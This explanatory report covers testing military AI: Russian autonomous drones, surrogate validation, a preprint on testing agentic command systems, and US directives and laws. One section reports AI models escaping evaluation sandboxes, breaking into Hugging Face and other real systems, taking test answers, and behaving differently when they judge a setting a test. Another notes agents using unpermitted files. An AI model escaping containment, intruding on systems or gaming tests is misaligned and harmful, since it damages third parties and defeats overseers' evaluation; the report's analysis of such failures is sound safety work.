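On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone, apparently of this newer type, hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) gives the fullest account. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where it chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks. The memory of the drone's computer was unencrypted, so investigators could see terrain images and code listing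 the types of target the drone was trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers in similar drones were Jetson Orins, but the account of the software comes only from Ukrainian officials.

| Function | Best published evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Flight without a pilot | No modem in late-2025 V2Us, no antenna on the newer Molniya | Demonstrated |
| Navigation by terrain images | Images stored in the Zaporizhzhia drone | Well supported there, presumed for the V2U |
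| Choice of target | List of target types in the Zaporizhzhia drone | Well supported, though the exact target is inferred |
| Coordination in a group | Coloured wings and flights in formation | Inferred |
| Accurate recognition | No published trial | Unknown |

UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) reports that Rob Lee, an American military analyst, believed in December 2026 that Russian target recognition still made many errors. Such errors don't necessarily help the defender, since a drone that misjudges its target may still kill people, as the one that hit the wall did.

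### From wreckage to a performance estimate

Testing a defence against such a drone starts with recovering one and working out how it performs. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026) describes how a Ukrainian laboratory does this. Researchers document the drone's basic features, take it apart, trace the components to their manufacturers and determine what each part does. They also look at the workmanship, because an improvised attachment suggests an experiment, while an airframe built to carry the part suggests regular production. The work can take months or years, and some chips remain nearly impossible to decipher without the manufacturer's help.

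Simple optics can turn a component into an estimate. If a camera image is N pixels wide and covers an angle θ, an object of width w at distance d covers about

N × w / (2 × d × tan(θ/2)) pixels.

Suppose the camera image is 1,920 pixels wide and has a 60-degree field of view. A car 4 metres long, seen from the side, covers about 13 pixels at 500 metres. If the model needs 20 pixels to recognise a car, the drone has to come within about 330 metres. Fog or a poor lens would shorten this distance. If analysts can also read the software, they can run it on labelled pictures and measure its errors directly.

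Recovered drones are a biased sample because drones that succeed usually destroy themselves, so analysts who rely on intact ones may underestimate the type. One jet-powered Geran-3, a Russian relative of the Shahed, reached the laboratory intact because it had run out of fuel and landed in sand. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* explains that Ukrainian troops obtained an earlier drone with automatic final guidance because jamming stopped it before it could lock on. Autonomous drones worsen this bias, since jamming a control link no longer brings them down. The newer Molniya also carries a circuit that destroys it when somebody opens the cover, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026).

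### Building a surrogate and checking it

Armies rarely have enough captured drones to shoot at, so they build threat surrogates. In 2025 the US Air Force asked companies for 16 copies of the Shahed-136, with an option for 20 more (Defense One, 2025). It wanted a "1:1 copy (form, fit and function)", but with a range of 50 miles instead of more than 1,000. The shorter range matters little if the test covers only the last part of the flight. A copied airframe can be used to test a radar or a gun, but testing whether a decoy fools the drone would also require the enemy's recognition software, or software that makes similar mistakes.

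Validators then must check that the surrogate resembles the real threat. In the United States, a joint office of DOT&E and the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees this work and assesses the uncertainty in each comparison. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity* reports that the office supported 14 validation efforts in fiscal year 2025.

A small mismatch can reverse a test result. The strength of a radar echo is proportional to σ/R⁴, where σ is the drone's radar cross-section (how large it appears to radar) and R is its distance. A radar detects the drone once the echo exceeds a fixed minimum, so the detection range is proportional to

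σ^(1/4).

If the surrogate's radar cross-section is four times the real drone's, the radar detects it from 4^(1/4) = 1.41 times as far away. A radar that detects the surrogate at 5 km would detect the real drone at about 3.5 km. At 30 metres per second, that cuts the warning time from 167 seconds to 118. A crew that needs 140 seconds of warning would therefore pass every trial but have too little time in combat.

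The surrogate only has to match the enemy drone in the features that affect the defence being tested. For a defence that uses radar and interceptors, validators should check the radar echo, speed and manoeuvres, but the colour of the wings may be irrelevant. If the defenders find drones by sound, the engine noise has to match too.

### When a jamming test no longer predicts success

| How the drone reaches its target | Effect of jamming the control link |
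|---|---|
| A pilot steers by radio | Can stop the attack at any point |
| A pilot steers by radio, then software locks on | Can stop it only before the lock |
| A pilot steers through an optical fibre | None |
| Software navigates and chooses the target | None |

Let r be the share of attacking drones that need a radio link throughout, and j the share of those that a jammer stops. The jammer stops r × j of all attackers. If j is 90%, it stops 90% of attackers when every drone needs a link, but only 18% when one in five does. The original test measured j correctly, but the mix of attackers has changed.

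Interviews by CSIS, summarised in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), suggest that automatic onboard guidance during the final approach raises Ukrainian drones' hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%. These figures don't come from a controlled trial. The guidance also makes up for unskilled pilots, so resistance to jamming may account for only part of the increase.

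Without a radio signal, defenders also lose a way of detecting the drone. They have to use radar, cameras or microphones, and then hit it physically. The chance of stopping a drone with a single interceptor becomes

P(detect) × P(launch in time, given detection) × P(hit, given launch).

If a defence has three stages that must all succeed, with hypothetical success rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, it stops about 50% of drones. Testers should report each stage separately, because a better interceptor won't help a crew that hears the drone too late. Ukraine's acoustic network, Zvook, can detect drones up to 4.8 km away and has a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, according to The Decoder. Results for a radio-silent drone should not include any warning from a radio detector.

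In July 2026 Ukraine announced the first confirmed interception of the newer Molniya. Euromaidan Press reports that the same types of interceptor accounted for 43% of the Molniyas Ukraine brought down in March. That figure leaves out interceptors that missed and Molniyas that got through, so it is not a success rate.

### Trials with surrogates and crews

The U.S. Army's *Army-industry collaboration advances counter-UAS technology* describes Warden, a counter-drone trial the Army ran over a week and a half. Seventeen companies tried jammers, lasers and an interceptor drone against more than a dozen types of drone, which flew mock attacks, including one by a swarm. The companies collected data throughout to improve their systems, so Warden was mainly a developmental test. A fair final score would need different drones and flight paths.

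In July 2026 a Pentagon counter-drone task force assessed the Bumblebee V2 interceptor drone at Fort Benning, Georgia. *Pentagon's C-UAS organization testing new red-air UAS*, by Roaten, reports that the task force used several types of target drone. Using different targets helps show whether an interceptor works only against one shape or speed.

The number of targets limits what such trials can prove. If a defence destroys all 16 of the Air Force's Shahed copies in independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the share that would get through is

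1 − 0.05^(1/16) = 17%.

With all 36 copies, the bound is still 8%. Both figures apply only to the tested conditions, and usually to drones that arrive one at a time. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites reports of Russian drones flying in groups of two to six. Suppose a crew has 120 seconds of warning and needs 40 seconds for each interception. It could stop every drone that arrives alone in a trial and still let three of six through when they arrive together. DOT&E therefore wants surrogates to match the threat in quantity as well as size and capability.

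As in the proposed test of Patriot crews, testers should send the surrogates without warning and mix in friendly drones. For safety, a surrogate flying near people will usually need a radio link so that testers can stop it, but the enemy drone has none. If the defenders' sensors pick up that link, the trial will overstate how easy the enemy drone is to find.

### How long a result lasts

The Ukrainian researchers estimate that an effective countermeasure takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can make further changes after two or three. Russia could therefore make one to three more changes before the countermeasure is ready. Russia removed the V2U's modem within about three to five months. A jamming test in August 2025 against an exact copy of July's drone could have been out of date by October.

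Not every change affects every result. Suppose modifications arrive at random, λ per month on average, and a share s of them would invalidate a particular test. The chance that the result still holds after t months is

e^(−s × λ × t).

With one modification every 2.5 months, λ is 0.4 per month. If every modification invalidates earlier test results, a result has a 14% chance of still being valid after five months. If one in four does, the chance is 61%. The formula probably overestimates how long a successful defence will keep working, because Russian engineers don't make changes at random. The researchers say that Russia introduces other technology when it sees a drone becoming less effective.

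Testers can save time by recording which features of a drone each result depends on, so they repeat only the tests that a change affects. Retraining the drone's recognition model, for example, could make a decoy useless, but earlier interceptor trials would remain useful unless the new software also made the drone dodge. Adding a jet engine would invalidate those trials, because the interceptors might no longer catch up. In autumn 2026 the laboratory found a magnetometer, which measures the Earth's magnetic field, in a Geran. If it helps the drone navigate, Ukraine would need to repeat tests of satellite-navigation jamming, but not necessarily those of interceptors.

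DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for continuously updated drone surrogates and warns that adversaries develop weapons faster than testers can produce validated models of them. Laboratories can sometimes provide early warning. The intact Geran-3 that Ukrainian researchers received in 2025 had a jet engine, a camera and a modem for relaying signals between drones. Large numbers of jet-powered drones followed about half a year later, roughly the time needed to develop a countermeasure. But one aircraft could not show whether Russia would mass-produce the design. Preparing for every experimental design Ukraine finds would waste scarce engineers' time on many that never enter mass production, while waiting for proof of mass production may delay a countermeasure until it is too late.

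## Testing AI agents for command and control

Armed forces now want AI agents for command and control, the work of setting an aim for troops and adjusting their orders as the situation changes. Test results for these agents can go out of date even if nobody alters their software. An agent keeps notes from earlier sessions and acts on them, so it may behave differently after a month in service.

### The Pentagon's Agent Network

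On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, the second of seven flagship projects in its January AI strategy. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the project with the US European, Pacific and Southern Commands. The first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

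According to the announcement, Agent Network will undergo "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, and does not select or strike targets by itself. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes a wider role, from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The two accounts are compatible if a person approves every strike. Even then, the agent's errors can affect the choice of target, because it determines which options the commander sees. No test results appear to be public.

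### Where the eight assumptions come from

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether tests can support a promise like the Pentagon's. The paper is an August 2026 preprint and has not gone through peer review.

The team screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 practices. A practice counted only if the document made clear what testers examine, at which stage, and against what criterion. The team sorted the practices into eight dimensions: how well the system does its job, its speed and cost, robustness, consistency between runs, differences in performance between groups or conditions, security, safety, and teamwork with operators. It also assigned them to three stages of a system's life: testing the parts, testing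 the integrated system, and monitoring after deployment.

The researchers asked what each practice assumes about the system under test. They kept only the eight assumptions that the descriptions stated or directly implied. They then compared these with seven properties of agents, such as persistent memory and the ability to reorder goals, and interviewed about a dozen experts.

### What testers assume about a system

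Three of the assumptions are about specifiability, which means that testers can describe the system well enough in advance to choose test cases. Richard and colleagues illustrate these assumptions with imagined command systems.

- Testers assume that they can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one. An agent might propose moving a maintenance unit between support areas, and also moving the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack starts. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester who tried only the first would miss the dangerous one.
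- Testers assume that they can specify the inputs. An agent that tracks ships for a naval task group decides for itself which radars and aircraft to query. If it queries different ones in fog, testers can't easily tell whether the fog or the change of sources altered its answers.
- Testers assume that the system's connections to other systems stay the same. When another country joins a coalition, its own agent brings new rules of engagement and secrecy rules, and the list of connections that testers certified is out of date.

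Another three concern stability.

- Repeated trials should be independent samples of the same behaviour. But two headquarters can give a planning agent the same problem and receive different plans, with no mistake by either staff.
- Test evidence should remain valid until somebody declares a change. The ship-tracking agent hands its notes to the next watch, including its own guesses alongside real observations. Those notes affect what it does next, but the software version is the same, so no rule calls for a new test.
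- The objective should stay fixed. An agent may move a town up its priority list because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the new list looks the same in both cases.

Composability is the assumption that testing a system's parts reliably shows how the whole system will perform. A planning agent might assign supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three subagents, each of which returns a plan that is workable on its own. But if the supply plan places a battalion north of a river on Tuesday and the strike plan places it south of the river, testing each subagent separately cannot reveal the conflict.

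Supervisability is the assumption that an operator understands the system and has the authority and time to stop it. An agent that reallocates units as their status changes produces more proposals during heavy fighting, when officers have less time to read them.

Agents make these problems worse because one step affects the next, but some of the problems existed before agents. The drone that mistook a snow-covered bus for an armoured vehicle had also received an input that its testers did not anticipate, and language models already give different answers to the same question.

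### Fifty steps at 99%

Suppose that an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that any wrong step ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n. With 99% success per step and 50 steps, this gives

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61, or 61%.

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. To complete 50 steps without an error 95% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. By the rule of three, testers would need to observe about 3,000 independent steps without an error to show this with 95% confidence.

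An agent's memory can make an error-free run of a long task less likely than its single-step failure rate implies. Testers often measure a single step with correct inputs, but in a long task the agent also uses its own earlier notes. If it wrongly records at step 5 that a bridge can carry 60 tonnes, it may send every later convoy across. If such mistakes accumulate and the failure rate rises steadily from 1% at the first step to 3% at the fiftieth, the chance of an error-free run is about 36%.

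Memory can also make the true figure higher, because errors that share a cause tend to occur in the same run. Suppose the agent misreads its orders at the start of 2% of runs and then gets half the steps wrong, but makes no mistakes in other runs. It averages 99% success per step, and 98% of its runs contain no error.

Error correction can raise or lower an agent's chance of success. If the agent checks each step and repairs 80% of its mistakes, the share of wrong steps falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of success over 50 steps rises to about 90%. But a checker can also "correct" steps that were right. If it also spoils 1% of the correct steps, about 1.2% of all steps end up wrong, and the chance of success drops to 55%, lower than with no checker.

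Richard and colleagues write that when agents pass work to each other, an error seems more authoritative each time an agent relays it. Whether the error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. Testers therefore can't predict mission success from the success rate per step and have to run whole missions.

Evaluators should also run each mission several times. Suppose two agents attempt ten missions, ten times each, and both succeed in 90 of the 100 runs. One always fails the same mission, while the other fails each mission once. A commander can avoid the first agent's failures by giving that mission to people, but cannot do the same with the second agent, which might fail any mission.

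### Sound evidence and a weak argument

An assurance case needs an argument that links the evidence to the claim. Richard and colleagues think the main problem lies in this argument, because the properties of agents weaken it even if the evidence is accurate and the claim is clear.

A hypothetical agent plans supply routes. In May, testers run it through 300 independent missions, starting each time with an empty memory and ten data sources, and it never fails. They correctly conclude that its failure rate under those conditions is below 1%. By July the agent has two months of notes, uses 14 sources and delegates part of the work to a subagent that nobody tested. The May result still holds for the agent as tested, but anyone applying it to the July agent has to explain why these changes make no difference, and the test records don't contain that explanation. An evaluation harness like Mystic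 Depot could repeat the 300 missions in July, but if it loaded a fresh copy of the agent, it would again test one without notes.

Richard and colleagues worry that tests could meet the formal requirements without showing how an agent behaves in the field. An official could then point to the completed test programme and say that the Pentagon had kept its promise of rigorous testing.

### Claims that tests can support

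The preprint derives ten narrower claims that could replace a broad one such as "the system is safe for command and control". Many of the methods for testing these claims are immature, but the preprint doesn't conclude that agents are untestable.

Testing can aim to show that an agent is reliable for a limited mission. For example, a supply agent might be tested only on planning road convoys for one brigade from ten named sources. Developers of self-driving cars already work this way. They specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself, then sample scenarios from that range. The method is harder to apply in war because an opponent will try to create conditions outside the specified range.

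Testers also need to recognise a bad process behind a good answer. An agent may find a safe route by opening a file it had no permission to read, and a test that scores only the route would pass it. Testers therefore have to record each source and tool that the agent uses. Developers often use a language model to read these records, as in automated red-teaming, but Richard and colleagues warn against relying on such judges. In one study they cite, researchers rewrote agents' stated reasoning but left their actions unchanged, which raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. The preprint recommends using model judges for exploration and for sorting cases, but not for certification.

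Separate software can enforce some rules by checking each action the agent proposes before it takes effect. For example, it could block any order to a unit outside the brigade. Testers can examine this checker much more thoroughly than the agent, and sometimes prove mathematically that it follows its rules. But nobody can yet write "follow the commander's intent" as a rule that such software could check.

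A system with several agents needs to be tested as a whole. The preprint cites an experiment in which two models each complied with fewer than 3% of malicious requests on their own, but an attacker who combined them obtained unsafe results 43% of the time. The experiment did not involve a command system, but it shows that models that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination.

Even a test of the whole assembly can be inconclusive if results vary a lot between runs. A study in the preprint found that the reported effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than this random variation. Suppose a new arrangement of subagents raises mission success from 80% to 83%. With 100 independent runs of each version, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points, so testers could not tell whether the new arrangement helped.

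### When test evidence expires

Because the agent keeps changing in service, Richard and colleagues say officials have to keep renewing the decision to field it. They want test evidence to have defined expiry conditions and someone to take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty. For the supply agent, the evidence might expire after 90 days, or sooner if someone connects a new data source or the success rate in a weekly check falls below 90%. These numbers are invented. Richard and colleagues call the choice of such thresholds a primary unresolved issue.

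Testers can detect changes in a fielded agent by keeping a frozen copy of the version they certified. From time to time, they give the copy a sample of the requests that the fielded agent received and compare the answers. Suppose two runs of the frozen copy choose different routes for 8% of requests, while the fielded agent and the copy differ on 25%. Most of the difference then comes from what the fielded agent has accumulated since certification. The change may be an improvement, for example if the agent has learned that a road is mined.

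A monitor that compares each month's success rate only with the previous month's can miss a slow decline. If the rate falls by one percentage point a month and the alarm is set for a three-point drop, the alarm will not sound all year, even though the rate falls by 12 points. Comparing each month with the original test results would trigger the alarm in the third month.

When testers find a fault, correcting it may take several steps. If an officer deletes an incorrect bridge limit from the agent's notes, it may remain in a summary that the agent has already sent to a subagent. The correction has to reach every copy before the next convoy leaves.

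A unit could avoid much of this work by wiping the agent's memory after each session, which would keep the test conditions closer to those in the field. But it would lose much of the benefit, since the ship-tracking agent is useful partly for giving each new watch an up-to-date picture.

Army Cyber Command, which defends and attacks computer networks, has publicly described fielding AI agents gradually. *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that people check the agents' work daily, retrain them if necessary and let them do more on their own as they prove themselves. The article gives no error rates or thresholds. Retraining also changes the agent, so some of the evidence for giving it more independence may no longer apply.

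### Human oversight and other gaps in the preprint

The preprint does not assess how to test supervisability. Doing so would require experiments with operators, which fall outside the documents it reviewed, and a stable measure of the agent's performance to compare with the operators' trust in it. The gap is large because the Pentagon's main reassurance about Agent Network is that commanders "remain in charge of every decision".

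That reassurance could fail if officers receive more proposals than they can check. If an agent sends an officer 120 proposals an hour and a proper check takes three minutes, the officer can check only 20 of them, or one in six. The approval rate doesn't show whether officers are coping, because it rises both when the agent gets better and when officers stop reading, as may have happened with the officer who kept accepting Maven's detections. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when operators reject a proposal and why. Testers could also plant bad proposals among the good ones, as in the proposed test of Patriot crews.

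Other limits make the preprint's findings tentative. It covers public documents, so classified programmes may have solved some of these problems, and testers may have informal methods that nobody has written down. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts. They inferred from descriptions, rather than from their own experiments, that agents break the eight assumptions.

Human staffs arguably break most of the same assumptions. Officers remember, change their priorities, consult new sources and misunderstand each other, yet armies judge them in exercises and then rely on them. A fair trial would therefore compare a headquarters that uses agents with one that doesn't. However, many headquarters might use the same model, whereas human staffs differ from one another. Richard and colleagues warn that systems built on one or two models can all fail together for the same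 reason, and a trial in a single headquarters would not reveal this risk.

### Agents that left the test environment

On 16 July 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face did not know at first which model powered the agents, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an environment without direct internet access and with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models got out of that environment and took solutions to the test from Hugging Face's production database.

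Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, its models broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

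The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest continued its attack, another reasoned that it must still be in a simulation, and the newest eventually stopped. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison.

Incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If they had been spread evenly, a tester examining 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of finding none. But four of the six occurred in the same scenario, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Testers could have found the danger without any test runs by checking that name and the scenario's network connections.

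Anthropic later tested two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in a simulation of one of the incidents. They took harmful actions much less often than the original model but still at "concerning rates", and only after stating that their environment was a simulation. The company was cautious about applying these results to the real world. If a model behaves differently when it treats a situation as a test, even an accurate test result may not hold in the field. Richard and colleagues describe this weakness.

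### Making the test range safe

Anthropic concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system that runs its models. It named precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, such as checking every route to the internet before a test, watching the logs during the test, and telling the model which systems are off limits. Such instructions are not enough by themselves, since an agent may ignore or misunderstand them.

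A test range for command agents also has to keep their messages inside it. If an agent in an exercise orders a fictional battalion to move and the order reaches a real headquarters, somebody may obey it. Testers can connect the agent to replicas of the real systems. The replicas accept orders but do nothing with them.

Sealing the test range makes the test less realistic because the agent can choose only from sources that testers copied in advance, and its choice of sources is part of what they want to evaluate. A one-way link could bring in live data without letting anything out, but the agent could not send queries through it. Testers could start in a sealed range and later allow queries to a few real sources, with a person approving each query.

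### Telling an accident from an attack

The July incident was a reliability failure for OpenAI, but Hugging Face saw an intrusion by an unknown party. Hugging Face's staff had to contain the damage before they could find out who was behind it, and the correct response in the first hours was much the same whether the cause was a reliability failure or a deliberate attack.

Such a mistake could be more dangerous between armed forces. If an American agent strayed from a test into a Chinese military network, China would have little reason to believe it was an accident. A force could also mistake its own agent for an enemy attack, and its defenders might spend days looking for the enemy while the agent was still running.

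Complete records would help an agent's owner quickly determine whether the agent had carried out an intrusion. The records would have to show which agents were running, what each one did and which outside systems it contacted, and the agents must not be able to alter them. Investigators could then compare the records with the times and addresses of the intrusion. An opponent might not believe the result, but the force's own commanders would know what had happened.

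Some military agents may be designed to leave as few traces as possible. According to Help Net Security, Army Cyber Command has asked companies for a tool, code-named ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would enter an adversary's network, report back as little as possible and then delete themselves. It is unknown whether a working version exists. Limited reporting and self-deletion would help hide such an agent from an enemy, but they would also make it harder for the Army to reconstruct what went wrong if the agent reached a hospital or a water utility instead.

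## Rules and standards for testing military AI

Nearly all published rules for military AI require a process, such as a trial against a realistic opponent or a review by senior officials, before an armed force can field a system such as an autonomous drone or a command agent. A rule can also set a pass mark, for example that a drone must attack the wrong vehicle in fewer than 1% of engagements.

### Directive 3000.09

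The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds every part of the Pentagon and covers weapons from design to use. The Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress because it is an internal policy, not a law.

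The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. If the operator can step in and stop the attack, the weapon is still autonomous but "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if it finishes an attack on a tank its pilot has picked, but autonomous if a commander sends it into an area to find and attack tanks by itself.

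The main requirement is that both kinds of weapon allow people "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says the phrase has no formal or agreed definition. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described it as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how the weapon operates. A person doesn't have to approve every shot. The phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 revision. For example, a commander who sends an autonomous drone over a desert valley for 20 minutes, after scouts find no civilians there, exercises judgement by choosing the place and time. Launching the same drone over a market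 town would require far more control.

Testers can't measure "appropriate", but they can measure some of what it depends on. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or prompt the operator. If a drone's commander allows 20 minutes and a valley 5 km long, testers can count the runs in which the drone attacks after that time or outside that area. The directive also requires that trained operators understand the display and can switch functions off, and testers can check both.

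### What the directive requires of testers

The directive requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It gives no number for sufficient confidence. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so its drafters expected those thresholds to be set later.

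Developers must verify hardware and software, and testers must run developmental and operational tests, including repeated cyber tests. They must also look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that the weapon's algorithms can be reprogrammed quickly with new data. After the first operational test, any change to the weapon requires enough further testing to show that critical safety features still work. These duties apply to every weapon the directive covers, whether or not DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, oversees the programme.

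The glossary's causes of failure include malfunctions, coding errors and human mistakes, as well as jamming, decoys and enemy cyber attacks. One set of tests therefore has to cover both reliability failures and attacks. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, so a weapon that never fires would not meet the standard.

### Senior review and its exceptions

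Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. Before development, the officials check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check the test results, the operators' training and the plan for monitoring the weapon in service. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

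An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those originally approved. Officials have to decide what "substantially" means. For example, retraining a drone on pictures of snow changes its algorithm but may leave it within the original approval. If the enemy changes tactics every two or three months, as Russia does with its drones in Ukraine, a strict reading could require reviews faster than officials can hold them, while a loose one could let the weapon become very different from the one they approved.

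Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review. Operator-supervised weapons that fire at objects rather than people are also exempt if they defend drones, or if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks that are sudden or too numerous for a slower response. Patriot would probably be exempt when it protects a base, even though its automatic mode contributed to the best-known friendly-fire deaths involving automation. The testing duties would still apply to it.

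The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. It therefore leaves out the unarmed drone that marks vehicles for others to attack, and Army Cyber Command's proposed agents for entering enemy networks. Just Security finds it unclear where command agents, which plan operations, would fall. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would extend the directive to software that selects what a commander sees, even if it never fires a weapon.

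A weapon's category can also become unclear during a mission. Just Security describes a swarm of drones launched against a particular formation of tanks, which counts as a specific target group. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected. A test in which the tanks stay together would not show how the drones behave when the tanks scatter.

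It is hard to judge how well the review works. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo it (Breaking Defense, 2023). Either no proposed weapon met the conditions, or those that did received waivers. In 2023 the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so legislators may know more than the public.

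Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, though it accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes. CSIS had described the earlier version of the review as "incredibly rigorous". These judgements are compatible because Human Rights Watch was assessing what the directive permits, while CSIS was assessing how carefully officials have to check it. A rigorous review could still have little effect if almost no weapon has to pass it.

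### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No revised version appears to be public, so outsiders still have to rely on the 2023 text. CSIS notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. Annual reviews could keep it current with the technology, but they also give each administration a regular chance to loosen it.

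The memorandum orders national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance even "outside intended operating conditions". Robustness is much harder to test. Testers can sample the conditions a system is intended for, but the conditions outside that range have no natural limit, and nobody knows how often each will occur.

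Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The limit on modification also protects test evidence, because a vendor that quietly updates a model can make earlier results obsolete. Testers could check whether a vendor can disable a system by disconnecting it from the vendor's servers and seeing whether it keeps working. The order came after a dispute with Anthropic. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March because it had rejected contract changes that would remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

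The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. White House officials review these before publication, and parts may stay classified. A separate roadmap is supposed to include an AI test range, if there is money for one. The memorandum binds agencies but gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court.

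### The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026

Each year Congress passes a defence authorisation act, which sets policy and spending limits for the Pentagon. The fiscal 2026 act became law in December 2025. Its main provisions on AI testing and security are in Title XV.

- Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to form a cross-functional team on assessing AI models by 1 June 2026. The team has until 1 June 2027 to produce a common assessment framework, covering matters such as performance, testing and security. The department then has to assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028.
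- Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. The policy has to address threats such as prompt injection, tampering with models and model extraction, and include standards for testing and monitoring.
- Section 1513 requires a security framework for companies that develop or host AI for the Pentagon, which the department is to write into its procurement rules. It covers the physical security of computers as well as software.
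- Section 1532 orders the Pentagon to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, or by its parent High-Flyer, from its systems.

The public record doesn't show whether the Pentagon met the June deadlines. The first assessments under section 1533 may come long after the systems enter service. A model the Pentagon fielded in January 2026 could be in use for two years before the deadline for assessing it.

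Sections 1512 and 1533 could lead to duplicate tests or to useful cooperation. Suppose one team, working under the security policy, tests a language model's resistance to prompt injection, and another, working under the assessment framework, tests how often the model invents bridge limits. If they test different versions of the model, neither team can tell whether a filter that improved resistance to prompt injection also made the model invent limits more often.

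Section 1532 excludes products by origin, so it requires no testing. This protects against backdoors that testers might never find. However, it would also exclude a Chinese model that had resisted every attack, and it does not address backdoors in American models trained on poisoned data.

### The fiscal 2027 bills

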